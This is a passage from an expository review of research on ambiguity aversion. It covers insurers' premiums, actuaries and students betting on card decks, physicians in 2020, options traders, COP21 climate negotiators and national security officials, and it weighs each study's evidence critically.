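When the correction is redone, the result depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The mean premium hardly differed, at about 1.6 times the expected loss when the firms agreed on one figure and about 1.7 times in both ambiguous cases. The median rose from $1,000 for the agreed figure to $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for the conflict, and the last two are well above $1,250. The typical participant therefore still seems averse to ambiguity, but much less so than the actuaries who priced the computer warranty.

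The prediction about conflict had less support. Across all hazards, premiums were 4.5% higher for conflicting figures than for the range, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). For fire, they were 8.3% lower, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). They were 8.5% higher for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes, but neither difference was significant.

In the fire scenario, insurers judged the modelling firms as predicted. All the participants thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on an estimate of 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. Yet fire was the hazard for which disagreement lowered the premium. If doubts about the experts' competence drove prices up, the effect should have been strongest for fire.

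What insurers expect of experts seems to depend on the hazard. Insurers have long records of house fires, so 70% did not find it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. For hurricanes, only 34% said the same, and 52% found the agreement unusual. Some modelling firms and insurers had revised their estimates after seven major hurricanes hit the United States in 2004 and 2005, so two firms that both named exactly 1% may have looked overconfident. Climate negotiators in Paris, who faced disagreeing experts in a later experiment, may find precise agreement equally surprising.

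### How a target turns a profit into a loss

The insurers in these surveys priced financial losses. Managers often face a different kind of loss, which is missing the target their superiors judge them against. A project that returns 10% makes a profit, but its manager has failed if the target was 16%. If people judge outcomes relative to a reference point, as prospect theory holds, a company can change its managers' attitude to ambiguity just by moving the target.

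*Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) describes a 2002 study by Ho, Keller and Keltyka in which participants chose between two investments. One had a known chance of missing, or of beating, a target return. The other's chance could be anywhere within about 20 percentage points of that figure. The study had two tasks, which measured the return in different ways.

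| Task | Known chance | Range for the ambiguous investment | Share choosing the ambiguous investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on investment, target 16%: chance of missing it | 60% | 40% to 80% | 59% |
| Return on investment, target 16%: chance of beating it | 63% | 42% to 84% | 34% |
| Internal rate of return, target 15%: chance of missing it | 65% | 45% to 85% | 65% |
| Internal rate of return, target 15%: chance of beating it | 68% | 47% to 89% | 38% |

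In both tasks, the share of participants choosing the ambiguous investment was 25 to 27 percentage points higher when the description emphasized missing the target. This shift is more informative than any single share because the participants answered both versions of each task.

Sozzo presents the results as evidence about managers, but the participants were MBA students. Sozzo reports 40 of them, while Cabantous and colleagues report 39 in one experiment and 40 in the other. With samples this small, neither the 59% nor the 65% differs clearly from an even split. The study supports the claim that a target changes people's attitude to ambiguity, but not the stronger claim that most people prefer ambiguity when they expect to miss the target.

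The chances were also all between 60% and 68%, so the study can't show what happens when a miss is unlikely. Viscusi and Chesson (1999) varied the chance of a loss in a study of business owners. According to Sozzo's summary, when a loss was unlikely, ambiguity made people fear that the true odds were worse, and they preferred the known chance. As the loss became more likely, the fear weakened, and beyond a crossover point they hoped that the true odds were better and preferred the ambiguous option.

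Business owners therefore resemble the customers in the 1989 insurance experiments more than they resemble the insurers. An owner or customer who faces a probable loss can hope that the estimate is wrong, and loses little more if it is right. An insurer has promised to pay, so it loses money on every policy if its estimate turns out too low.

### How far hypothetical prices can be trusted

The insurers in these surveys named hypothetical prices, so a bad price lost them neither money nor customers. In a real market, competition might force an insurer to drop much of its mark-up. The scenarios were also short, and several actuaries complained that they didn't know how large a loss the company could afford, which is one of the first things they would check before pricing a real risk. Those who answered may also differ from those who did not, particularly among the reinsurers.

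Experiments with real stakes would be hard to arrange, and real premiums are hard to interpret because two policies rarely differ only in how well the insurer knows the odds. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe one case with an outside estimate of the odds. Before the 1986 football World Cup, a television manufacturer promised Belgian customers a refund if Belgium won, and paid about $30,000 to insure against a cost of $300,000. Bookmakers offered odds of 25 to 1 against Belgium, so the expected loss was about $11,500, and the premium was more than two and a half times that. Ordinary expenses and profit account for some of the difference, and the bookmakers' odds may have been wrong.

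Insurers have also withdrawn from markets where they could not estimate the odds. In 1985 and 1986, American insurers refused to cover pollution, medical malpractice and day-care centres, among other risks. They argued that liberal court decisions had made the potential losses incalculable, or that they could no longer predict the risk. Their refusal resembles that of the six actuaries who would not price the computer warranty, five of whom faced linked failures with unknown odds. But the size of the losses was as uncertain as their probability, and insurers may also have expected the courts to keep raising awards, in which case they withdrew because the odds were bad rather than unknown.

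The direction of the survey results is more reliable than their size. In tasks close to their daily work, actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers all asked for higher prices when the chance of an unlikely loss was unknown. It is less clear whether their employers' actual prices include the same mark-up. According to *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, the prevailing methods of pricing cover for natural disasters leave out the uncertainty in catastrophe models' projections. If so, any allowance for ambiguity has to come from the judgment of the people who review the model's price, who work under competitive and regulatory pressures that a mailed questionnaire cannot reproduce.

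## Whether statistical training and experience reduce ambiguity aversion

Actuaries in the mailed surveys may have asked for higher premiums for sound business reasons or out of professional habit, so their answers do not show whether statistical training makes people more comfortable with unknown odds. Researchers have also offered actuaries bets on playing cards, which involve no customers or regulators. Others have measured how physicians, options traders and finance students respond to uncertainty about real events.

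### Aversion as a mistake in combining probabilities

Training should help if ambiguity aversion is a mistake in arithmetic. A player can think of Ellsberg's unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, in which the mix of balls is drawn first and then a ball is drawn from that mix. To find the overall chance of winning, the player combines the probabilities of the two stages, a step economists call reducing a compound lottery. A player with no reason to favour either colour then arrives at one half.

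Skipping this step can make a lottery look worse than it is, even when all the odds are known. Suppose a cautious player values a 25% chance of a prize at 20% of the prize's value, a 50% chance at 45% and a 75% chance at 65%. A fair coin decides whether the player draws from a deck with 25% winning cards or one with 75%.

- If the player combines the stages, the chance of winning is ½ × 25% + ½ × 75% = 50%, and the lottery is worth 45% of the prize.
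- If the player values each deck separately, the lottery becomes a coin toss between 20% and 65% of the prize. That is 20% for certain plus an even chance of another 45%, and 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.45 is only about 40%.

Uzi Segal proposed in 1987 that ambiguity aversion arises because people misjudge compound lotteries. In Halevy's 2007 experiment, the ambiguity-averse subjects were largely the ones who made this mistake, and he called it "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox". Other researchers found the same link among students and in a representative sample of Americans. If Halevy is right, governments have little reason to build ambiguity aversion into their policies, because they would be copying a mistake. The economist Valentina Bosetti writes in an article for Bocconi University that if people avoid ambiguity because they struggle with complex odds, those who price complex risks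 for a living should be nearly immune.

### Actuaries and students with the same decks

Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested this prediction in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (2023). They studied 84 people in a temporary laboratory at an international congress of actuaries in Berlin in 2018. These participants had 13 years of relevant experience on average, and 90% had a master's degree or a PhD. The comparison group was 125 social science students at Bocconi University in Italy. Actuaries could win €200, but the researchers paid only one in ten of them. Students could win €20, and the researchers paid each of them for one choice.

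Participants bet on the colour of a card and chose the winning colour themselves. In the simplest bet, half the cards in the deck were red and half black. In the others, the researchers varied how the deck was put together and whether participants knew the odds. Participants chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts, which showed how much the bet was worth to them. The table gives the average percentage of a bet's value that participants would give up to have the simplest bet instead.

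| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with equal chances | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with equal chances | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with unknown chances | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Unknown mix of 100 cards | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The lottery in the second row tests whether people combine probabilities. Students marked it down by 13.6%, although its overall chance of winning is exactly 50%. Actuaries marked it down by only 2.3%, which does not differ significantly from zero after correction for the number of tests. Yet the two groups disliked the unknown mix equally. On average, actuaries valued a bet on the simple deck at €89 and a bet on the unknown mix at €71.

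Aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to the unknown mix were also much more weakly correlated among actuaries than among students. The premiums for avoiding the compound lottery with 25% or 75% red cards and for avoiding the unknown mix had a correlation of 0.48 for students and 0.11 for actuaries. When Aydogan and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two aversions was 0.92 for students and 0.06 for actuaries.

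The average premiums were equal, but more of the actuaries were neutral. *Economic Rationality* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 57% of actuaries and 38% of students were neutral on the unknown mix. No actuary preferred the unknown mix, so the other 43% were averse. Dividing the average premium by that share shows that they gave up about 45% of the bet's value on average. The 62% of students who were not neutral, including any who preferred the unknown mix, gave up about 31% on average. Half of the actuaries treated all the decks alike, as Savage's theory requires, compared with 16% of students. Some actuaries explained afterwards that they had deliberately treated unknown odds like known ones.

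Training may therefore make more people neutral to ambiguity without lowering average aversion. This could happen if people with mild aversion accept the statistical argument and people with strong aversion do not. The result could also be due to chance, since only 32 actuaries were averse and a few extreme answers could have raised the average.

The results contradict the claim that ambiguity aversion is only a failure of arithmetic. Of the 35 actuaries who departed from neutrality in at least one bet with unknown odds, 15 had valued both compound lotteries correctly, compared with only 19 of the 96 students who departed from neutrality. Arithmetic still seems to matter, because 20 of the 21 actuaries who misjudged a compound lottery also departed from neutrality. But someone who answers carelessly will do both, so some of this overlap would exist even if the two were unrelated.

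The experiment also can't separate the effects of training and selection. Actuaries differ from Bocconi students in age, subject and income, and people who enjoy probability may choose to become actuaries. Years of work experience made no difference among the actuaries. The Bocconi undergraduates had more trouble with the complex lotteries than the graduate students did.

General mathematical ability may not be enough. In a 2015 experiment by Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, engineering students reduced compound lotteries no more often than other students, although the link between reducing compound lotteries and ambiguity attitudes was somewhat weaker among them. In a similar test, climate negotiators reduced compound lotteries more often than most student samples but less often than the actuaries.

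### Physicians at the start of the pandemic

All the bets with cards had an even chance of winning, so they can't be used to measure likelihood insensitivity. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, measured both aversion (b) and insensitivity (a) in the United States in April 2020. They recruited 127 physicians and 130 other people through an online survey company, which phoned the physicians' employers to confirm their profession.

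Participants could win $10 by betting on whether the daily number of new COVID-19 cases in the country would fall by more than 5%, rise by more than 10%, or do neither. They made similar bets on the Dow Jones share index. The averages in the table come from the researchers' regression without control variables.

| Group and subject of the bet | Aversion (b) | Insensitivity (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, share index | 0.17 | 0.81 |
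| Others, share index | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| Physicians, COVID-19 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Others, COVID-19 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Physicians were modestly averse to ambiguity, no less than other people. Their aversion was the same for the disease as for the share index. If they had felt competent to judge the pandemic, the competence effect should have made them less averse to betting on it. But most were probably not specialists in infectious disease, and in April 2020 even specialists knew little about how the pandemic would develop.

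Insensitivity was high in both groups. Under the straight-line formula for matching probabilities, the average physician treated a 10% chance of a change in case numbers like a known 33% chance, and a 90% chance like a known 50% chance. For the share index, the other participants' average insensitivity index, a, was above 1, so they valued a bet on two of the three events slightly less than a bet on one.

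Gao and colleagues conclude that physicians handled uncertainty better than the public on the stock market but not on COVID-19. The advantage shrank because the public's insensitivity fell from 1.05 for shares to 0.86 for COVID-19, while physicians' hardly changed. The public may have improved because the news was full of case numbers. The evidence that the advantage depends on the subject is weak, however, because the difference between the gaps, 0.24 for shares and 0.07 for COVID-19, was not statistically significant.

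The scores probably also contain a good deal of error. Members of the Dutch panel had an average *a* of nearly 0.8 before von Gaudecker and colleagues adjusted for random mistakes, so the physicians look much like ordinary Dutch adults on the unadjusted measure. Physicians were under great pressure that month, and time pressure raised insensitivity among students in Rotterdam.

In the regressions with control variables, people with a master's degree or a doctorate were much less averse than people without a bachelor's degree, by 0.41 and 0.31 on the b scale. The simple averages, however, do not support the conclusion that education reduces aversion. A doctorate was the highest qualification of 83% of the physicians, and 52% of the other participants had no bachelor's degree, yet the physicians were no less averse on average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the other variables the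 researchers controlled for.

### Why insensitivity is the clearer mistake

Economists disagree about whether a rational person can be averse to ambiguity. Itzhak Gilboa and Massimo Marinacci, among others, argue that someone without enough information to settle on a probability makes no mistake by refusing to act as if they had one. Few economists defend insensitivity, because an insensitive person prices the same bet inconsistently.

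For example, physicians valued a bet on one of the three COVID-19 events like a known 38% chance on average, and a bet on two of them like a known 45% chance. A dealer could buy the two-event bet from someone with these valuations for the equivalent of a 45% chance, split it into two single-event bets and sell them back for the equivalent of 38% each, or 76% in total. The person would end up with the same bet and less money. Someone who is averse but not insensitive avoids this loss, because their prices for the two single bets never add up to more than their price for the combined one.

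### Options traders and private investors

Professional options traders price uncertain events for a living. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked them to price bets with known odds and bets on the future value of various shares. For known odds, the traders' prices matched the expected value, so they would have priced a 30% chance of $100 at $30. Most people do not price known risks so consistently.

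On the shares, the same traders broke the rules of expected utility. An event affected their prices more when it made an impossible gain possible, or a possible gain certain, than when it only made the gain more or less likely. This is the pattern insensitivity produces. The traders had learned to price known odds correctly, but they did not apply this skill to events whose odds they had to judge themselves.

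Fox and colleagues trace the pattern to the traders' beliefs. People often give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the event as a whole. Suppose a trader who does not dislike ambiguity thinks each of three possible price movements has a 40% chance and each pair of them has a 60% chance, and acts on these beliefs. The standard formulas would give b = 0 and a = 0.4, because they assume a person's beliefs about the three events add up to 100%. A high a can therefore come from inconsistent beliefs, which statistical training might correct, as well as from distrust of one's own estimates.

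Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues surveyed Dutch investors who bet on shares and Bitcoin. Those who knew more about finance also tended to have lower insensitivity, but not lower aversion. Aversion was instead correlated with dislike of ordinary risk. The link with knowledge is a correlation, like the difference between actuaries and students, and people who already understood probability well may have been more likely to learn about finance.

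### Learning from share returns

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving the same people different amounts of information. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, did so with 64 finance students in Rotterdam. The students priced options worth up to €20 on shares newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange, without knowing which companies they were. Each option paid out if the share's price rose, fell or barely moved on its 21st trading day. The students saw no earlier returns for one share, the returns from the first five trading days for another, and those from the first twenty for a third.

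The median insensitivity was 0.32 among students given no returns and 0.19 among those given a month of returns (p = 0.04). A week of returns made no difference. With no aversion, a student with an insensitivity of 0.32 gives a 10% chance a weight of 23%, and one with 0.19 gives it 18%. A month of returns therefore brought the students closer to expected utility, under which the weight would be 10%, but they still overvalued small chances. Some of the remaining error may not be due to ambiguity, because people also overweight small chances when the odds are known, and Baillon and colleagues did not compare the options with bets on known odds.

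The fall in insensitivity is less certain than the medians suggest. The analysis that found it left out students who gave contradictory or impossible answers, 18 of the 64 in the one-month condition. When Baillon and colleagues estimated a model on all the choices, the fall was about half as large as when they excluded the contradictory ones, and only marginally significant.

Aversion did not fall when students saw a month of returns, but there was almost none to begin with, and the median student was slightly optimistic even without information. The experiment therefore can't show whether information would reduce aversion in people who strongly dislike ambiguity. Aversion was a more stable trait than insensitivity. The correlation between students' scores with no returns and with a month of returns was 0.68 for aversion and 0.28 for insensitivity.

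Experiments with samples from urns do not settle the question. In the business-school experiment, students disliked an urn less when they had seen a larger sample from it. But *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (2024) reports that samples changed people's attitudes strongly in some earlier studies, mildly in others and not at all in others, and suggests that difficult tasks and biased starting beliefs explain some of the disagreement. Seeing a sample also differs from training, because it reduces the ambiguity of one urn, whereas training is supposed to change how a person deals with whatever ambiguity remains.

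### How training would change the appeal of long shots

Together, the experiments suggest that training and information mainly improve how people handle probabilities. Trained people combine known odds more accurately and are probably less insensitive to changes in likelihood, but on average they dislike unknown odds about as much as untrained people do. The lower insensitivity matters for decisions about unlikely gains, where insensitivity makes ambiguity attractive.

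If training reduces a person's insensitivity from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves their aversion at 0.17, the physicians' average, the straight-line formula gives the following matching probabilities for a gain.

| Chance as the person judges it | Before training (a = 0.8) | After training (a = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 90% | 50% | 66% |

The person's preference doesn't change at an even chance of winning, so this effect of training can't show up in bets like those the actuaries made. At a 10% chance, the person still prefers the unknown odds, but much less strongly. They now seek ambiguity only when the chance of winning is below 29%, rather than 39%. A trained person who dislikes ambiguity as much as before would therefore be less attracted to ambiguous bets with a small chance of winning, and more willing to take ambiguous bets they would probably win.

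The assumed halving is generous. Seeing a month of returns lowered the median student's insensitivity by about two-fifths at best, and those students had data on the shares they were betting on. In the nearest comparison for professional training, physicians were less insensitive than the public by about a quarter for shares and less than a tenth for COVID-19. Someone deciding on a venture without precedent has no earlier returns to study, so any reduction would have to come from their general training.

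## Climate negotiators, elected politicians and security officials

Statistical training seems to make people better at combining probabilities but no more willing to accept unknown odds. Officials who negotiate treaties or plan military operations may lack that training, but they often have years of practice at acting on uncertain forecasts. Economists have measured the attitudes of climate policymakers and trade union leaders to ambiguity directly, by offering them bets with known and unknown odds. Studies of security officials have instead measured how they react to precise probabilities and how sure they are of their own estimates. None of these experiments tested a group of elected politicians.

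### Four urns at the Paris climate conference

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, report an experiment with 80 people who attended COP21, the December 2015 United Nations conference in Paris that produced the Paris Agreement on climate change. The participants came from 49 countries. Forty-three were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation, 19 represented non-governmental organisations, ten were researchers, four were from the private sector and four put themselves in none of these groups.

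An interviewer spent about 15 minutes with each participant, asked some questions about global warming, and then described four urns of red and black balls:

- a known urn, with 50 balls of each colour;
- a coin-toss urn, with only red balls or only black ones, depending on the toss of a fair coin;
- an experts' urn, which held only red balls according to one expert and only black ones according to another;
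- an unknown urn, with 100 balls in unknown proportions.

Participants compared the known urn with each of the others, in random order. They chose their own winning colour for each urn, then picked the urn they would rather bet on or said that they were indifferent. A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in 50 would play for real money, so an even chance of winning was worth about 50 cents on average. Berger and Bosetti expected participants to take the task seriously anyway, since they had made time for it in a busy schedule.

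For comparison, 189 students at Bocconi University made the same choices on computers. They could win €15, and each received payment for one randomly drawn choice.

| Alternative to the known urn | Group | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn | Conference participants | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Unknown urn | Students | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9.0% |
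| Experts' urn | Conference participants | 51.3% | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Experts' urn | Students | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.3% |
| Coin-toss urn | Conference participants | 30.0% | 51.3% | 18.8% |
| Coin-toss urn | Students | 17.5% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

Of the 80 participants in Paris, 57.5% were averse to ambiguity (95% confidence interval about 47% to 68%), almost exactly the average of the 40 Ellsberg experiments that Oechssler and Roomets collected. Twelve preferred the unknown urn, whereas none of the actuaries in Berlin did. Choosing the known urn cost nothing, so the experiment does not show how much the Paris participants would have paid to know the odds.

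The conference participants in Paris leaned in the same direction as the students in their choices, but they were averse less often. Todesco, in *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, an article for Bocconi University, writes that policymakers "behaved just like students", which is true only of the direction. Berger and Bosetti report that the groups differed significantly on all three comparisons. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the unknown urn, 0.09 for the experts' urn and 0.002 for the coin-toss urn, so only the last difference is clear. The groups also differed in age, payment and setting. Two-thirds of the students had taken classes on decision making under uncertainty, but they were still averse more often than the participants.

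### Disagreement between experts

The coin-toss urn tests whether people can combine probabilities, as the two-stage card bets did for the actuaries in Berlin. The experts' urn has the same structure, except that nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right. If ambiguity aversion came from poor arithmetic, people who are averse to ambiguity should also tend to avoid the coin-toss urn. The table gives the share of each group that was averse to the unknown urn.

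| Attitude to the other urns | Conference participants | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked the experts' urn | 83% (34 of 41) | 83% (98 of 118) |
| Did not dislike the experts' urn | 31% (12 of 39) | 49% (35 of 71) |
| Disliked the coin-toss urn | 75% (18 of 24) | 70% (23 of 33) |
| Did not dislike the coin-toss urn | 50% (28 of 56) | 71% (110 of 156) |

Ambiguity aversion was associated with dislike of the experts' urn in both groups. Its association with dislike of the coin-toss urn was weaker than this among conference participants and absent among students. Berger and Bosetti also used both attitudes together to predict which conference participants were neutral towards ambiguity. Participants who were indifferent about the experts' urn had 14 times the odds of being neutral (p = 0.001), while indifference about the coin toss did not reliably predict neutrality (p = 0.46).

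They conclude that policymakers' aversion does not necessarily come from an inability to calculate. That is clearly right for 22 of the 46 averse participants, who treated the coin-toss urn as exactly as good as the known one. The other 24 overvalued or undervalued the coin-toss urn, and poor arithmetic may have influenced their choices.

The close link with the experts' urn is less informative than it looks, because the odds are unknown in both that urn and the unknown urn. People who like known odds will avoid both, as will people who follow the rule of thumb "take the number you know". Berger and Bosetti also accept that some participants may have ignored the experts, although the instructions described the experts as experienced people with excellent track records. To those participants, the experts' urn would be just another urn with unknown contents.

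People were no more averse to disagreement between experts than to a lack of information. Fewer participants in Paris and at Bocconi avoided the urn whose contents experts disagreed about than the urn whose contents were unknown. The survey of American insurers found no reliable difference between their responses to conflicting estimates and to an agreed range.

### Negotiators and the other participants

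Only 43 of the 80 participants were negotiators, so the headline figure could mislead about them. When the urn's contents were decided by a coin toss, 35% of negotiators were indifferent between that urn and the known one, compared with 70% of the other participants. The two groups were closer on the unknown urn, where 30% of negotiators and 24% of the others were neutral.

The results followed the same pattern by country of origin. Among participants from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 74% were indifferent about the coin toss, compared with 28% of those from elsewhere. The shares who were neutral towards the unknown urn were 29% and 25%, respectively. Role and origin overlap, since 37% of the negotiators came from OECD countries, compared with 73% of the other participants, so it is impossible to say whether role or origin mattered for the coin toss.

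Berger and Bosetti conclude that these characteristics affect how people handle two-stage odds but not their attitude to ambiguity. The samples are too small to rule out an effect on attitude to ambiguity. The difference in neutrality between negotiators and others is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to 25. The experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the one between the conference participants and the students.

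### Limits of the Paris experiment

All the bets offered an even chance of a gain, so, like the actuaries' card bets, they don't show how the same people treat unlikely outcomes. They also leave out losses, which are the main concern of climate policy. Berger and Bosetti argue that taking ambiguity aversion into account would justify larger cuts in emissions, for instance when experts disagree about the probability of a climate catastrophe. A catastrophe is an unlikely loss, and although many people dislike ambiguity about such losses, a preference between urns at even odds is not evidence that negotiators do.

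The participants were volunteers, and delegates who agree to spend a quarter of an hour on questions about urns may be unusually curious about uncertainty. The order of the interview could also have affected their answers, because the climate questions came first and included conflicting forecasts from different models. Participants may therefore have had scientific disagreement in mind when they heard about the two experts.

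The urns were also unrelated to the participants' jobs. Berger and Bosetti chose a neutral task because it was easy to explain and to pay for, and they mention the competence effect as a reason behaviour might differ at work. For example, a negotiator who has followed climate science for twenty years might prefer a bet on future temperatures to a lottery with the same judged odds. Participants in Paris were not offered such a choice, but their answers to the climate questions show how far they trusted their own judgment.

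### How participants used climate forecasts

Those questions were part of a larger study by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, of 217 conference participants from more than 100 countries, over half of them negotiators. Participants estimated how likely it was that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C by 2100, given the pledges countries had already made. They thought 2 to 3°C the most likely range. The median participant gave an 8% chance of staying below 2°C, although the conference ended with an agreement to stay "well below" that level.

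The interviewers then asked participants to assume that global emissions would stay roughly constant after 2030, showed them what 30 climate models predicted under that assumption, and asked for the four probabilities again. According to Bosetti and colleagues, someone without private knowledge about the models should adopt the forecast. About 19% of participants did so almost exactly, 61% moved toward it, and 18% did not change any of their probabilities.

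The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities. Moving ten percentage points from one temperature range to another, for example, produces a distance of 0.14. Participants' first estimates were on average 0.41 away from the forecast. Their second estimates were 0.21 away from the first and 0.32 away from the forecast, so participants gave the models less weight than their own prior beliefs. They moved closer to the forecast when the chart showed each model's prediction, rather than just the mean and the range that covered 90% of the predictions.

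This study measures how people revise their beliefs, not their attitude to ambiguity, because participants never chose between known and unknown odds. A person could be neutral towards ambiguity and still trust their own estimate more than a model's. Resisting the forecast may also be reasonable, since a participant who suspects that all 30 models share an error should keep some probability outside the range the models predict. Some participants may have found constant emissions implausible and kept answering the original question.

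Negotiators stayed further from the forecast than the other participants, and unlike the others they did so even when they were not confident in their first estimates. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Berger and Bosetti classed participants as quantitatively more sophisticated if their second estimates were close to the forecast, and found that 21% of the more sophisticated and 33% of the less sophisticated were neutral towards ambiguity in the urn experiment (p = 0.23). If some negotiators were defending a national position, this classification partly reflects politics, so the comparison is a poor test of whether skill with numbers changes attitudes to ambiguity.

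Only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100% on the climate questions, even though these concerned their own field. The researchers rescaled the other participants' answers. In earlier studies of questions with several possible answers, lawyers and options traders usually gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which can be mistaken for likelihood insensitivity.

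### Union leaders betting on elections

Trade union leaders resemble elected politicians more than most negotiators do, because they usually depend on their members' support and elections matter to their work. *Do trade union leaders violate subjective expected utility?* (Maffioletti and Santoni, 2005) reports two experiments in which Italian union delegates and leaders priced bets that offered possible gains but no losses. Some bets were games of chance with known odds, while the ambiguous ones used Ellsberg's urns, a fictional election, or the real results of the 1999 European Parliament election in Italy and the United Kingdom.

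Like the options traders, the union leaders on average priced bets with known odds at their expected value, but their prices for ambiguous bets were inconsistent with subjective expected utility.

Like the Paris urns, these bets measure attitudes to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti list the study among those that have confirmed ambiguity aversion outside universities. But Maffioletti and Santoni stress that behaviour depended on the source of the uncertainty, differing between urns and elections, between the fictional election and the real ones, and between the Italian and the British results. A violation of the theory also need not mean aversion. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that the 57.5% from Paris would hold if negotiators bet on the outcome of a negotiation.

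### Security officials and precise probabilities

Intelligence agencies often describe chances in words. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency stated that it does not condone using percentages to express likelihood. One reason for such rules is the fear that a number makes a guess look like solid knowledge. Ambiguity aversion would explain why that is dangerous, because officials who prefer known odds might more readily support a risky operation once someone has put a figure on its chances.

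Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials in two advanced military education programmes. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The researchers also surveyed 3,017 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

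Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or support for local forces, and rated their support for the action on a seven-point scale. Some read the probabilities in words and others in numbers. In one version of the hostage story, for example, it was either "likely" or 65% likely that the hostages were at the suspected compound.

Stating the odds as numbers did not increase support. Among the larger group of officials, 208 students at the National War College, it lowered support by 0.10 points on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.49). Support dropped significantly in only one of the nine combinations of story and odds, the hostage rescue with middling odds. The 199 officials in the second programme read only that combination, and numbers lowered their support too.

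| Group reading the hostage rescue with middling odds | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|
| Officials at the National War College | −0.92 |
| Officials in the second programme | −0.81 |
| Public | −0.98 |

The officials in the second programme were also more willing to wait for further information when they saw numbers (4.11 points, compared with 3.14 for words). The results did not support the fear that numbers push officials into action, but the evidence for the opposite effect among officials comes from a single story.

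Even there, the cause may be a difference in beliefs. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35%, "likely" as 65% and "very likely" as 80%, but they cite an earlier review by Mosteller and Youtz in which people typically read the same words as 16%, 69% and 85%. Someone who read them that way would give the raid a 59% chance of freeing the hostages, while a reader of the numbers would calculate 52%. They would also think harm to civilians less than half as likely as a reader of the numbers would. Participants saw the seven phrases in order on a scale, which should have narrowed the gap, but the version in words may still have described a better operation.

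The experiment tests how officials react to precise language and reveals little about their attitude to ambiguity, because both versions of the story warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A figure of 65% was therefore no more a known probability than the word "likely".

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from analysts' confidence in that judgment. An analyst can estimate a 65% chance from ten good sources or from one doubtful informant. Ellsberg's rule puts a lower weight, ρ, on the best guess when it comes from the doubtful informant. A test of officials' ambiguity attitudes would have to keep the 65% fixed and change only the evidence behind it.

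### Confidence in one's own estimates

In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to give their own probabilities on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose one of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. The officials who used percentages were also 14% less accurate on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and what turned out to be true. The worst performers accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, which was not significant among officials in the better half of the sample.

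These results concern overconfidence, not attitudes to ambiguity. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later studied overconfidence in 1,894 national security officials and reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced it. Such training could change officials' decisions a good deal even if their attitudes to ambiguity stayed the same, because an official who lowers an estimate from 90% to 70% will back fewer operations.

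### Whether elites differ from other people

Researchers could learn about ministers by testing students if elites and ordinary people responded to uncertainty in the same way. Berger and Bosetti, Friedman and colleagues, and Bosetti and colleagues each gave a comparison group the same tasks as the elites. Bosetti and colleagues used MBA students who had prepared for months to play country delegates in a simulated climate negotiation in Rotterdam. The table shows what each comparison measures.

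| Task | What it measures | Elite group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between the known and the unknown urn (Berger and Bosetti) | Attitude to ambiguity | 57.5% averse | 70.4% of students averse |
| Choice between the known and the coin-toss urn (Berger and Bosetti) | Handling of risk with known odds | 51% indifferent | 71% of students indifferent |
| Estimates of warming after seeing forecasts (Bosetti and colleagues) | Revision of beliefs | 19% adopted the forecast | 25% of MBA students adopted it |
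| Estimates on 35 questions (Friedman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 98% did better than random guessing | 81% of the public did |

Elites did better than the comparison groups on some measures and worse on others. The security officials estimated probabilities far more accurately than the public, but switching from words to numbers made both groups more extreme and less accurate. The MBA students in Rotterdam began with similar beliefs about warming to the conference participants in Paris, but ended closer to the forecast. The style of the chart made no difference to the students. They were also less confident in their first estimates, with a median of 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the conference participants. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that a sense of expertise and power may make policymakers more confident and less open to advice.

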